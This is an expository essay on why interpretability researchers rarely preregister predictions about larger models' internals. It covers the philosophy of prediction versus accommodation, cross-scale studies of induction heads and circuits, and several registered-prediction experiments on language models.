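# Preregistered predictions in interpretability research and why they are rarely made

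## What it means to preregister a prediction about a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the computation inside neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs. Most of the field's detailed findings come from small or mid-sized models, and researchers often suggest that these findings carry over to larger ones. One way to test this is to preregister a prediction, which means writing down what the larger model should contain, with a date that others can check, before looking inside it. United States law requires preregistration for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it in the 2010s after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Interpretability researchers still rarely preregister their predictions.

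### What there is to predict

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the values it computes as it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and inspect its internals, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

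Most current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Induction heads are a much-studied kind. When a passage repeats, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and carries forward the word that followed it, which lets the model continue the repetition. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task.

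Neurons and attention heads make poor units of meaning because a single one can respond to several unrelated things, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes. Many researchers therefore study features instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that stands for a recognisable property of the input, such as being written in French. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. To find out whether a head or a feature matters, researchers use ablation, which means removing it or overwriting its value and seeing what the model does without it.

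A prediction about internals is about how a model gets its answer, which the answer alone seldom reveals. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People would add and carry, but the transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

### Exploring and confirming

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines preregistration as "committing to analytic steps without advance knowledge of the research outcomes". Preregistration is meant to separate exploratory work, in which researchers search data for hypotheses, from confirmatory work, in which they test an existing hypothesis on data they have not seen. Neither is inferior, and *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* points out that the aim is only to show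 readers which is which.

The harm comes from presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first, which the psychologist Norbert Kerr named HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known". Researchers can do this without being dishonest. Nosek and colleagues describe how hindsight makes people think they expected an outcome all along, and how researchers who have seen the data can reach a result through a series of reasonable choices that they would have made differently with other data. An interpretability researcher has many such choices, with hundreds of attention heads to look at, several ways to ablate each, and no fixed set of prompts to try them on.

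A registered report takes the commitment further. Researchers send their question and method to a journal before they have results. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal accepts the paper in principle. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan, and the journal does not reject the paper for disappointing results.

Large models usually exist before anyone predicts anything about them, which complicates preregistration. Nosek and colleagues see no obstacle in principle. A palaeontologist can predict what fossils still in the ground will look like, and an economist can predict government figures that nobody has yet read. Whether a prediction can be preregistered depends on who has seen the data and what they have told others. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of language and vision models, offers a working rule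 for already public models. A prediction counts as frozen if the researchers computed it from the features of single models before they calculated any score comparing the new models with others.

### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it in advance. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising fact cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction imaginary.

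The modern debate is more about how a theory was developed than about whether it came before the data. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Astronomers knew of the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but it counts as a prediction of the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

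On the strong view, prediction is better in itself. The philosopher Ronald Giere even argued that data used to build a hypothesis do not support it, because they could not have refuted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives Colin Howson's counterexample. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, notes the share that are black, and proposes that about the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, yet the data support it very well.

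The weak view is that successful prediction is a symptom of something else that deserves credit. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues for it with a coin example. One person watches 99 tosses with no apparent pattern, then states a theory that lists those outcomes and adds heads for toss 100. Another writes down the same 100 outcomes before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory, but only the second person's forecast of toss 100 deserves any trust. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$. Even if only one person in a billion could reliably foresee tosses, the odds that the second person was one of them rather than a lucky guesser would exceed $10^{20}$ to one. Maher therefore takes the success as evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange objected that the contrast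 vanishes if the coin alternates between heads and tails, since the onlooker can then forecast toss 100 just as well.

Deborah Mayo emphasizes the severity of a test. A test is severe if the hypothesis, were it false, would probably have failed. If a class's average exam score is calculated from the pupils' own results, the claim about the average has passed a severe test even though it came from the data. But if a researcher searches a survey of dozens of childhood experiences for links with later traits, some links will turn up by luck, and picking those out afterwards doesn't test them. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog, defends preregistration but denies that a hypothesis must precede the data to be well tested. That is hard to reconcile with the categorical rule of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration,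 that the same data cannot both generate and test a hypothesis.

The two views have different consequences for preregistration. If prediction counts in itself, the date of the prediction matters most, and a registry exists to expose accommodations presented as predictions. If prediction is only a sign of something else that counts, readers also need to know how easily the test could have gone the other way and how many other predictions the same people made. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, draws this last point from Maher, who judges a method's reliability by its track record; a record made up only of published successes is misleading. Choi also notes that advocates such as Nosek and colleagues sometimes write as though they held the strong view, which most philosophers have given up. Rubin (2025) is more sceptical and argues that in some cases preregistration does not help readers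 judge severity at all.

Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén points out that someone with a prediction at stake has a reason to doctor the data, which someone fitting a theory to existing data mostly lacks. This worry is weaker for open-weight models, where a doubter can rerun the measurement.

The arguments for the weak view are better, and it sets a stricter standard. A prediction that every specialist would have made deserves little credit, no matter how early it was recorded.

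### The parts of a usable prediction

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, gives "this head is an induction head" as an example of a claim that nobody can strictly verify. Unless researchers set a numerical threshold before the analysis, a sceptical reader cannot tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. "Larger models will have this head too" is even vaguer. The fifth head of the fifth layer in one model has no particular counterpart in another, so "this head" can only mean a head that does the same job. The table restates the claim so that it can fail, using illustrative numbers.

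| Part | What the vague claim leaves open | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which larger models | The 30-billion-parameter model of the same family, in one named version, whose activations nobody on the team has seen |
| Component and measure | What makes a head "this" head | On 500 sequences of random words, each sequence repeated once: the share of attention each head directs from a word in the second copy to the word that followed it in the first |
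| Pass mark | How strong the effect must be | At least one head scores above 0.5, and ablating the five top heads removes at least half of the model's improvement on the second copy |
| Falsifier | What would count against it | No head scores above 0.2, or ablating the five removes less than a tenth of the improvement |
| Date of commitment | Whether the claim came before the look | Text and analysis code go to a public registry before the first run |

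The ablation clause guards against heads that clear the attention bar by luck, a problem that grows with the number of heads. Suppose a head that does something else entirely has a one in a thousand chance of clearing the bar. If heads vary independently, at least one such head will clear it about 13% of the time in a model with 144 heads, and about 86% of the time in a model with 2,000. The attention bar alone is therefore a demanding test in the smaller model but nearly worthless in the larger one.

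A falsifier should also rule out the most likely rival explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model that might handle gender by using professions as a proxy or by representing gender directly. Both findings replicate, so only their different predictions for unfamiliar kinds of input can distinguish them.

Some results will still land between the pass mark and the falsifier, and the plan should say in advance how to treat them. *LawKAN* (2026), a paper on a type of network layer rather than on interpretability, reports 130 registered entries. Of these, 83 met their threshold, 29 failed, 14 went in the predicted direction without reaching the threshold, and 4 were inconclusive or never tested. Counting the 14 near misses as successes would raise the success rate from 64% to 75%. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive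 a language model's training, keeps a separate class for predictions that could not be scored because an instrument or intervention failed its validity check, and never counts them as passes or failures.

### How binding the commitment is

Forms of commitment differ in how much an outsider can verify. A private note is the weakest, since readers have only the author's word for when it was written and whether the author also wrote down the opposite prediction. *LawKAN* made a slightly stronger commitment by recording each prediction in an internal journal before the run and offering the dated journal to editors and reviewers on request.

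The next kind of record is a hashed file in the authors' own repository. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any character of the file changes. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), on networks of language-model agents, records a timestamp and hash for each prediction and describes these as local records, "not a third-party registry". *Natural Ungrokking* froze its predictions at a labelled point in its version history and appended later changes as dated amendments. A hash shows that the text has not changed since the hash was computed, but not when that was. Authors who control a repository can also rewrite its history before releasing it.

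A public post is stronger, because strangers can read and copy it before the result is in. Its author can still delete it, or post several incompatible forecasts and later link to only one. A third-party registry prevents much of this. Binney requires a registration to have a timestamp, to be protected from unrecorded changes, and to be open to scrutiny eventually. Nosek and colleagues exclude AsPredicted, a popular web form for preregistration, under that last requirement because its users can keep completed forms private forever.

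The registered report is the strictest form of preregistration, and *Preregistration and Transparency* places it "one step beyond" a study registry. Outside reviewers examine the criterion for success before the result exists, and the journal commits to publishing the study even if the prediction fails. The evidence for registered reports is also better than the evidence for ordinary preregistration. Choi's review finds that researchers who preregister in the ordinary way often depart from their plans, and that close to half of the registrations on one large registry remain unpublished. Registered reports yield markedly fewer positive results than other papers, as one would expect if they reduce selective reporting.

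Even the highest rank on this scale does not make a vague prediction precise, and Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that some formats let researchers reintroduce flexibility while still calling their work confirmatory. A registry also does not prevent researchers from looking at results before they register. A clinical trial takes years and leaves traces, but a researcher can run an attention test on an open-weight model in an afternoon and register the "prediction" the next morning. It is therefore safest to register before the model's release, when the researcher could not have tested it.

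### Two views that a prediction can separate

The continuity claim is that researchers can predict the mechanisms of larger models from those they find in smaller ones. If the small models in a family share a circuit, people who accept the claim expect the next larger model to have it too, perhaps in a different place or in several copies.

The discontinuity view is that important mechanisms change abruptly at some scale or level of capability, even where behaviour changes smoothly. People who hold it can accept every finding about small models and still doubt that the findings apply to models beyond that point.

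When researchers examine a small and a large model and then report a matching mechanism, the match is consistent with either continuity or abrupt change between the models, because they were free to report whichever mechanism happened to persist. They can't select this way when they make a prediction about a larger model that nobody has examined. That prediction should usually pass if continuity holds, and fail more often if mechanisms change abruptly and the model lies past the break. How much the result can change anyone's mind depends on the mechanism. Someone who expects abrupt change in how models plan or reason may already accept that induction heads survive at any size, in which case a correct prediction about induction heads would give that person no reason to reconsider.

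## Comparisons across model sizes made after the fact

The case that mechanisms persist across model sizes usually starts with induction heads, because researchers have found them in both two-layer transformers and transformers with billions of parameters. Other studies follow a circuit across model sizes or compare the representations of whole models. In nearly all of this work, the researchers described the match or trend only after examining every model in the comparison.

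### Induction heads from two layers to forty

An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. The earlier head copies a record of the preceding word into each position, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came just before it. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This takes two attention layers in sequence, so ordinary one-layer transformers never develop it.

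Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, to find out whether induction heads account for most in-context learning. They use "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts a text better as it reads more of it. They measured it as the difference in average prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token (a word or part of a word). In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

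The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning gets weaker as the models get larger. In small transformers made only of attention layers, ablations indicated that almost all in-context learning came from these heads, and Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence "strong, causal". They rated it "medium, causal" for small transformers that also contain MLPs, layers of ordinary neurons, because attention layers and MLPs might produce in-context learning together. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which run from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and rated the evidence for these "medium, correlational". They also had only about 15 training snapshots of each full-scale model, against 200 for each small one, so the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning could more easily seem to coincide.

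The last argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is an extrapolation from small models to large ones, which the paper rates as "analogy". The measurements look alike at every size, and a change in mechanism would be expected to show up in them. The paper acknowledges one way it might not. Larger models have more heads, and other combinations of heads might form in the same window and together account for more of the in-context learning. The measure could also miss a change. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model end up with roughly the same score, but the larger model is already much better after the first ten tokens, and improving further from there is probably harder.

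One experiment in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes close to a prediction. Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that a single layer could form induction heads, which normally takes two. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with this change should acquire it, and they did. The paper gives no dated record of this expectation, but the test could have failed. However, the experiment varied architecture rather than model size, and they ran it only on one- and two-layer models.

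The same data show two changes as models grow. One-layer transformers have no induction heads, so someone who had studied only those models would have had no reason to expect them. Models with more than 16 layers begin to show a few heads that attend just as induction heads do but make the attended token less likely. Olsson and colleagues list these heads among their unexplained curiosities.

Later work has tied induction heads to training data as well as model size. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models on data in which a small part repeated many times. When repeated text made up 3% of the data, at the most harmful rate of repetition, the attention scores that identify induction heads fell to the level expected of a model about a third smaller. Overall performance fell to the level of a model at most 15%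 smaller. A prediction about a larger model's induction heads may therefore fail because of the training data, even if size has no effect. Hernandez and colleagues also extrapolated that repeating data twice would noticeably harm models the size of GPT-3, but they did not train one to check.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived when an induction head should appear in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the head's emergence. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the input length. Researchers would need a formula like this to make precise predictions in advance, but this one does not include model size.

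### Following circuits into larger models

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. A well-known earlier circuit came from a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to the right letter in multiple-choice questions. They picked 32 of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs, which together accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When they overwrote these 45 components with their values from a different question, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for that question.

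Their explanation of what the heads respond to was only partly right. They first simplified the most important heads, keeping only three dimensions of the information the heads use to find the right letter. The simplified heads worked as well as the originals on questions labelled A to D. They then guessed that these dimensions stand for "the nth item in a list". If so, the choice of labels should not matter, but with random letters the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance to be explained.

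The study is good evidence that the methods work on a large model, but not evidence of continuity across model sizes. When they had to name the letter, the Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%. So there was no smaller circuit to extrapolate from. People who hold the discontinuity view worry about this kind of case, although Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears late mainly because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data.

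They also mention a mechanism that one might have expected from work on small models. The model could attach each letter to the text of its answer, then look up the correct text and read off the letter, much as an induction head does. The attention patterns ruled this out, because the heads attend to the letters themselves. They made this remark only briefly and after seeing the result, but a registered prediction of this mechanism would have failed.

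Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared circuits across model sizes, which Chinchilla did not allow. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models trained on the same public text, and followed circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters through training on 300 billion tokens. One circuit identifies indirect objects, which lets the model complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Another produces the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as a stable algorithm whose components fluctuate. They add that Tigges and colleagues compared whole heads and did not test whether differences between circuits affected what they compute. The study still supports the continuity claim within the range it covered.

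### A strong trend that no single model shows

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how much a circuit's connections reveal about its mechanism. They gave five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task of the kind that induction heads perform, using common tokens in some tests and rare ones in others. They then ran a program that keeps only the connections that matter for the output. Three runs for each of five input conditions produced 15 circuits per model, or 75 in all.

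The circuits for common and rare tokens had different wiring but performed the same function. In every model above 70 million parameters, heads with the typical induction pattern were concentrated among the connections that all five conditions shared, which supports the view that the mechanism stays the same up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the extraction was noisy, most of all in the largest model. Three runs under the same input condition had 68–73% of their connections in common in the smallest model and only 21–27% in the largest, even though each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' test data. Anyone who compared model sizes by wiring alone could mistake this noise for a change of mechanism.

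The study also shows how pooling models can mislead. It measured the size of each circuit, as a share of all the model's connections, and the share of connections common to all conditions. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.96 across all the models, but the correlation within single models averaged 0.01. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses inside each group. Invented figures for nine circuits show how it can happen.

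| Model | Circuit size, three circuits | Share common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30%, 31%, 32% | 70%, 73%, 70% |
| Medium | 12%, 13%, 14% | 45%, 48%, 45% |
| Large | 2%, 3%, 4% | 25%, 28%, 25% |

Across all nine circuits the rank correlation is 0.91, because the small model's circuits score high on both measures and the large model's score low on both. Within each model the correlation is exactly zero, so a circuit's size relative to others in the same model does not predict how much of it is shared. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that correlations vanished or reversed in this way for 47 of 80 pairs of measures relating structure to function, and for 66 of 80 relating structure to internal representations.

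A pooled correlation can have some value in predicting a larger model, because such a prediction depends on differences between models and a real trend with size would produce this pattern. But the sample is then only five models, however many circuits the researchers extract from each. Two unrelated measures will put five models in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in 60, so among 80 unrelated pairs one would expect at least one perfect trend by chance.

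The five models also differ in ways other than size. The Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has fewer layers and heads than the one with 410 million, and it has about 10,000 possible connections, compared with 81,000 in the smaller model. A researcher extrapolating to the next model would have to choose between using parameters and using connections, which rank these two models in opposite orders.

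### Whether representations converge

Huh and colleagues (2024) made a broader form of the continuity claim, about whole representations. Under their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. Using captioned images, they compared each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and found that the overlap grew with capability. Three papers from 2026 disagree about what this means. Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for the agreement expected between randomly paired inputs. The trend with size survived for neighbour overlap but largely vanished for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that uses all the distances between inputs, so they limited the claim to local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues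 used larger sets of images, found that the overlap collapsed, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. In the third paper, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and found both local and global convergence.

*From Plato to Aristotle*, which also reports preregistered tests, traces much of this disagreement to the choice of measure. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but only 0.01% of 100,000, so the same test is finer and harder to pass on a larger set. The spanning trees add little, since about 88% of the links shared by the two models' trees join an input to its single nearest neighbour. The choice of layer can reverse the result. Three of the four earlier studies took the best score over all pairs of layers. Correcting that maximum for chance changed the trend with model size among the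 LLaMA-1 language models from 0.68 to −0.85. When the comparison used a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected trend kept its original sign. An analyst free to choose among these procedures could report convergence or its opposite from the same models.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite the hypothesis in support of a law that would make AI companies release a small "analog" of each of their most advanced models for outsiders to study. They claim that safety and interpretability interventions found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. In the main experiments they describe, researchers moved steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, to models six or eight times larger (from 0.5 billion parameters to 3 billion, or from 1 billion to 8 billion). The proposed analogs would have 0.5% to 5% of the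 full model's parameters, so the full model would be 20 to 200 times larger. The transfers also needed a mapping between the two models, which researchers can fit only if they have access to the larger one. Such transfers may be useful for controlling a large model, but they are not evidence that anyone could have described its internals beforehand.

### The choices that remain open

Retrospective comparisons can show that a mechanism recurs across model sizes. Olsson and colleagues found that their 13-billion-parameter model has attention heads that continue random repeated text, when they might have found none. Such a comparison cannot show that anyone could have predicted the recurrence, because analysts can decide what counts as a match after examining the larger model.

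Researchers comparing model sizes first have to decide which heads count as "the same". In earlier work on two-layer models, Olsson's group had identified induction heads from their weights. That is much harder in larger models with MLPs, so their 2022 paper defined an induction head by its behaviour. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. GPT-2 seems to do this through a different mechanism, based on word positions, so heads that behave alike can work differently. The definition also leaves open how strong the behaviour must be. Olsson and colleagues counted one translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model as an induction head, although it scored 0.85 for attention and only 0.20 for copying. When Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled induction heads in two ways, the heads were clearly concentrated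 in the shared core in the three largest models under one method and in the four largest under the other.

Thresholds and scoring rules also affect the results. Lieberum and colleagues' 45 components are those that reach 80% of the direct effect, and a different cut-off would have given a larger or smaller circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two to three, although their main conclusion held. The scoring rule made a bigger difference. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including those the search excluded. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

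These choices multiply, so three definitions of a head, three rules for choosing layers and three thresholds give an analyst 27 ways to look for a match. If each had a 5% chance of producing a false match, and they were independent, at least one would produce a false match about 75% of the time. In practice the analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a reader who sees only the final one can't tell by how much.

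Readers can take selective choices and exceptions into account when papers report them. Lieberum and colleagues state that they used six subjects on which Chinchilla did especially well, and Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a six-layer model whose removal had the opposite of the usual effect. Unreported failures are harder to allow for, because readers cannot know how many other circuits a research group looked for in a larger model and did not find.

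## Experiments with registered predictions about models

Registering predictions puts failures on record that a retrospective comparison can leave out. *Natural Ungrokking*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar of Harvard University, contains the fullest record so far. It has 42 entries on how language models acquire and lose grammatical rules: 22 passes, 12 failures, and 8 that the authors left unscored under their own rules. Other researchers have registered predictions about word learning, representations, and methods for scoring explanations of features. Only one of these studies tested a registered prediction about the internals of a model with more than 30 billion parameters.

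### A rule that a small model learns and then loses

Li and Sreedhar trained transformers with 11.5 million parameters and tested them on sentence openings such as "Sue cried because". The pronoun that matches the name is "she", but "he" is more common in the training text, so the two cues conflict. In a control item such as "Tom cried because", both cues point to "he". One model trained on web text preferred "she" on 94% of the conflict items by step 925 of 4,400. By step 3,500 it scored close to zero on them, although it still got the control items right and its training text still contained examples of pronouns matching names. Li and Sreedhar call this loss "natural ungrokking", after "grokking", the term for a network's delayed discovery of a general rule.

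Their explanation is that whether a model keeps a rule depends on how often the training text supports it. They trained 18 models, using two corpora, three amounts of data from each, and three random seeds for each combination. The models kept the pronoun rule in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name, and in none of the nine on web text. All four predictions about these runs passed. In an earlier pilot, they had predicted that too little data relative to model size would by itself make models lose rules. That prediction is one of the 12 that failed.

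TinyStories and web text differ in many other ways, so they next edited the text and kept everything else the same. Changing "she" to "he" after every girl's name in TinyStories eliminated the rule in all three runs. They repeated the experiment with a second rule, the choice of "an" before a vowel, and changed "an" to "a" in none, 50%, 67%, 75%, 90% or all of the cases. They predicted that accuracy would fall at every step, and it did, from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and 0%. If the edits had no effect, the six averages would come out in that order one time in 720. But hardly anyone would expect a model to keep a rule that its training text contradicts, so the result does little to distinguish between rival theories.

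Their prediction that they could restore the rule was riskier. They expected it to return when they added sentences with girls' names followed by "she" to the web text. It did not return at any frequency they tried, even three times the frequency of supporting sentences that sustains the rule in TinyStories. In case they had added the sentences too late, they registered an amendment and put all of them before the point where the rule had collapsed in earlier runs. One of the three runs followed the rule while the sentences continued but lost it after they stopped, and none recovered. The paper's main finding, that the edit which destroys a rule cannot restore it, therefore came from a registered prediction that failed. Without the registration, readers could not tell whether the authors had expected this result.

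### Gates and falsifiers

Li and Sreedhar used two kinds of validity gate to decide whether to score a prediction. The instrument gate checks the measure, which in much of their analysis is a margin, the log-probability the model gives to "she" minus the log-probability it gives to "he". A margin that never rises cannot show a fall, so a run counts only if its margin reaches at least 0.5 nats at some point, and at least two of the three runs must qualify. The intervention gate checks whether an edit has changed more than its target. If the edited text damages at least two of four unrelated grammatical abilities, they do not score predictions about that edit.

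The intervention gate left two predictions unscored that would otherwise have passed. Both concerned the middle dose of the pronoun edit, where all three runs lost the rule as predicted, but two of them also got worse at choosing between "a" and "an". Gates can also prevent a hypothesis from being falsified. In the experiment on timing, only one of the three runs with early sentences had a usable margin. The prediction about that margin got no verdict, and the falsifier for the experiment could not be tested because it needed the same measurement. Readers who distrust gates can count every unscored entry as a miss, which lowers the success rate from 65% of scored entries (22 of 34) to 52% of all entries (22 of 42).

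Seven groups of predictions also had a falsifier, a result that would count against the hypothesis behind the whole group. Two of these results occurred. One was in the restoration experiment, where no run recovered. The other was in the analysis of the margin, which relied on accuracy ending below 50% in every run on web text, but one run ended at 77%. Li and Sreedhar take this to refute only the claim about every run, and they keep their account of how models lose the rule. That may be reasonable, but a falsifier is a weaker test when researchers decide how much it refutes after seeing the result.

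Their theory of where the boundary of survival falls had a condition for falsification that was too strict. They predicted that, among the rules they tested, those with more support relative to the competing pattern would survive better, and that the gender rules would have the least support. Both predictions failed. Support and survival had a rank correlation of 0.8 in one group of web runs and −0.5 in the other two, with only three or four rules in each group. The condition still wasn't met, because it required a complete reversal, in which the two least supported rules survive and the two best supported ones disappear. They later found that their counting program had missed all the girls' names in the web text, and a simpler count seems to fit the results. They plan to test the revised theory on further models that they have trained but not yet evaluated.

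The tally depends on whether rows or predictions are counted. The ledger has a separate row for one successful clause of a prediction that failed as a whole. For the main edits to the pronoun rule, six of nine scored rows passed, or five of eight predictions.

Li and Sreedhar classify the margin as "mechanism", but it is calculated from the model's output probabilities. They predicted that it would cross zero as the behaviour collapsed, and the two events occurred within 100 steps of each other in both runs with a valid margin. This result links two measures of behaviour. The ledger's clearest entry about an internal quantity concerned the geometry of the vectors that represent words, and it ended as an instrument failure.

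They examined attention heads only after they knew the main results, and they label that work exploratory. In runs that kept the rule, a single head in the last layer accounted for 75–90% of all heads' contribution to the margin at its peak, and ablating that head removed nearly the whole margin. The last layer has two heads, and which one did this varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the head can't be identified by its position, even among models of the same size.

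### From small models to larger ones

Li and Sreedhar also registered predictions about larger models. They ran the same test items on snapshots saved during the training of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and of OLMo-1B, another open-weight model. Other organisations had trained these models on different text. The pronoun rule appeared early in all six, but the smaller models then lost it while still getting the control items right.

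Two of the four predictions passed. The main one was that smaller models would collapse more deeply, and the rank correlation across the five Pythia sizes was 0.894. A secondary prediction about reflexive pronouns ("himself", "herself") also passed. The prediction of how far the 70-million-parameter model would fall missed its threshold by 0.008, and a prediction about borderline cases also failed. The record is too short to strongly favour either continuity or abrupt change.

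The correlation is less impressive than it looks. With five models, a value of 0.894 arises when the two smallest rank in the predicted order and the other three tie, which fits the report that the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. If size made no difference and two of the five models happened to collapse, there would be a one in 20 chance that they were the two smallest, in the predicted order. Many specialists would also have guessed that larger models retain a rare rule better.

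The test at least shows why the wording of a prediction matters. Someone who had studied the 11.5-million-parameter model and predicted that larger models would lose the rule too would have been wrong for models with 410 million parameters or more. The authors passed because they had predicted a trend. They also predicted only behaviour during training and did not name any internal component. They edited the training text only for the smallest models, so nobody knows whether the frequency of support controls the rule in larger ones.

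*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar test across a narrower range. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object they cannot yet name, a bias that psychologists call mutual exclusivity. The study tested whether language models learn this bias from text alone. It compared "there is a cup and a book. this is a" with a version that inserts "that is a cup" before the last sentence. The insertion should make a model with the bias less likely to predict "cup" as the next word. In a pilot model with about 9 million parameters, it made the repeated noun more likely for all six pairs of nouns, presumably because parents repeat the same noun so often when talking to children.

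Cacioli then registered four hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and trained 45 new models on transcripts of speech to children. The models came in three sizes (2.9, 8.9 and 33.5 million parameters) and three lengths of training, with five seeds for each of the nine combinations. Cacioli required every hypothesis to hold in all nine. The first passed, as repetition made the noun more likely in 85–100% of the tests in every combination. The second, which also passed, was that apparent signs of the bias with made-up words would be at least as common when the text mentioned no familiar object, and so could not come from ruling that object out. The third was that more repetitions would raise the probability at every step for more than half of the items. It held in eight combinations but failed in the ninth, at 48%. The fourth hypothesis restates the first, so two of the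 three separate predictions passed.

The single failure came from the largest models with the longest training, which is where someone who doubts that the result scales would look for one. Those models also had the weakest repetition effect, 0.58 nats compared with 1.20 for models of the same size after a quarter of the training. According to a curve Cacioli fitted in an exploratory analysis, the effect would vanish in models that predict the text much better than any of the 45. Cacioli thinks such a model would have to memorise the corpus. A registered prediction for one larger model could have tested that, but the largest models in the experiment had 33.5 million parameters.

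### Predictions about representations

Theory can give a more precise prediction than a pattern in small models. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Dai Shi and colleagues derived predictions about when separately trained networks end up with the same representation. Their first theorem concerns linear autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Such a network can stretch or rotate its compressed representation without harming the reconstruction, as long as its final layer reverses the change. The training procedure, rather than the reconstruction task, therefore determines the representation and whether the distances between inputs will be the same in two networks.

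The second theorem is about contrastive learning, which trains a model to place related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. In a simplified setting, two models trained with different contrastive objectives should, with enough data, rank distances in the same order but give them different values. This would happen, for example, if one model's distances were the squares of the other's.

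In registered tests, the main predictions of both theorems held in the simplified models for which Shi and colleagues had proved them. Several of the predictions failed in trained networks that do not meet the theorems' assumptions. The theorems are still true, because they do not apply to such networks. Researchers who extrapolate a circuit from a small language model run the same risk, since their explanation may be right about that model and wrong about the one they care about. In another registered analysis, which used sentence encoders, the overlap between models' nearest neighbours stayed almost constant on larger sets of inputs, provided that the number of neighbours grew in proportion. This result bears on the dispute over whether representations converge.

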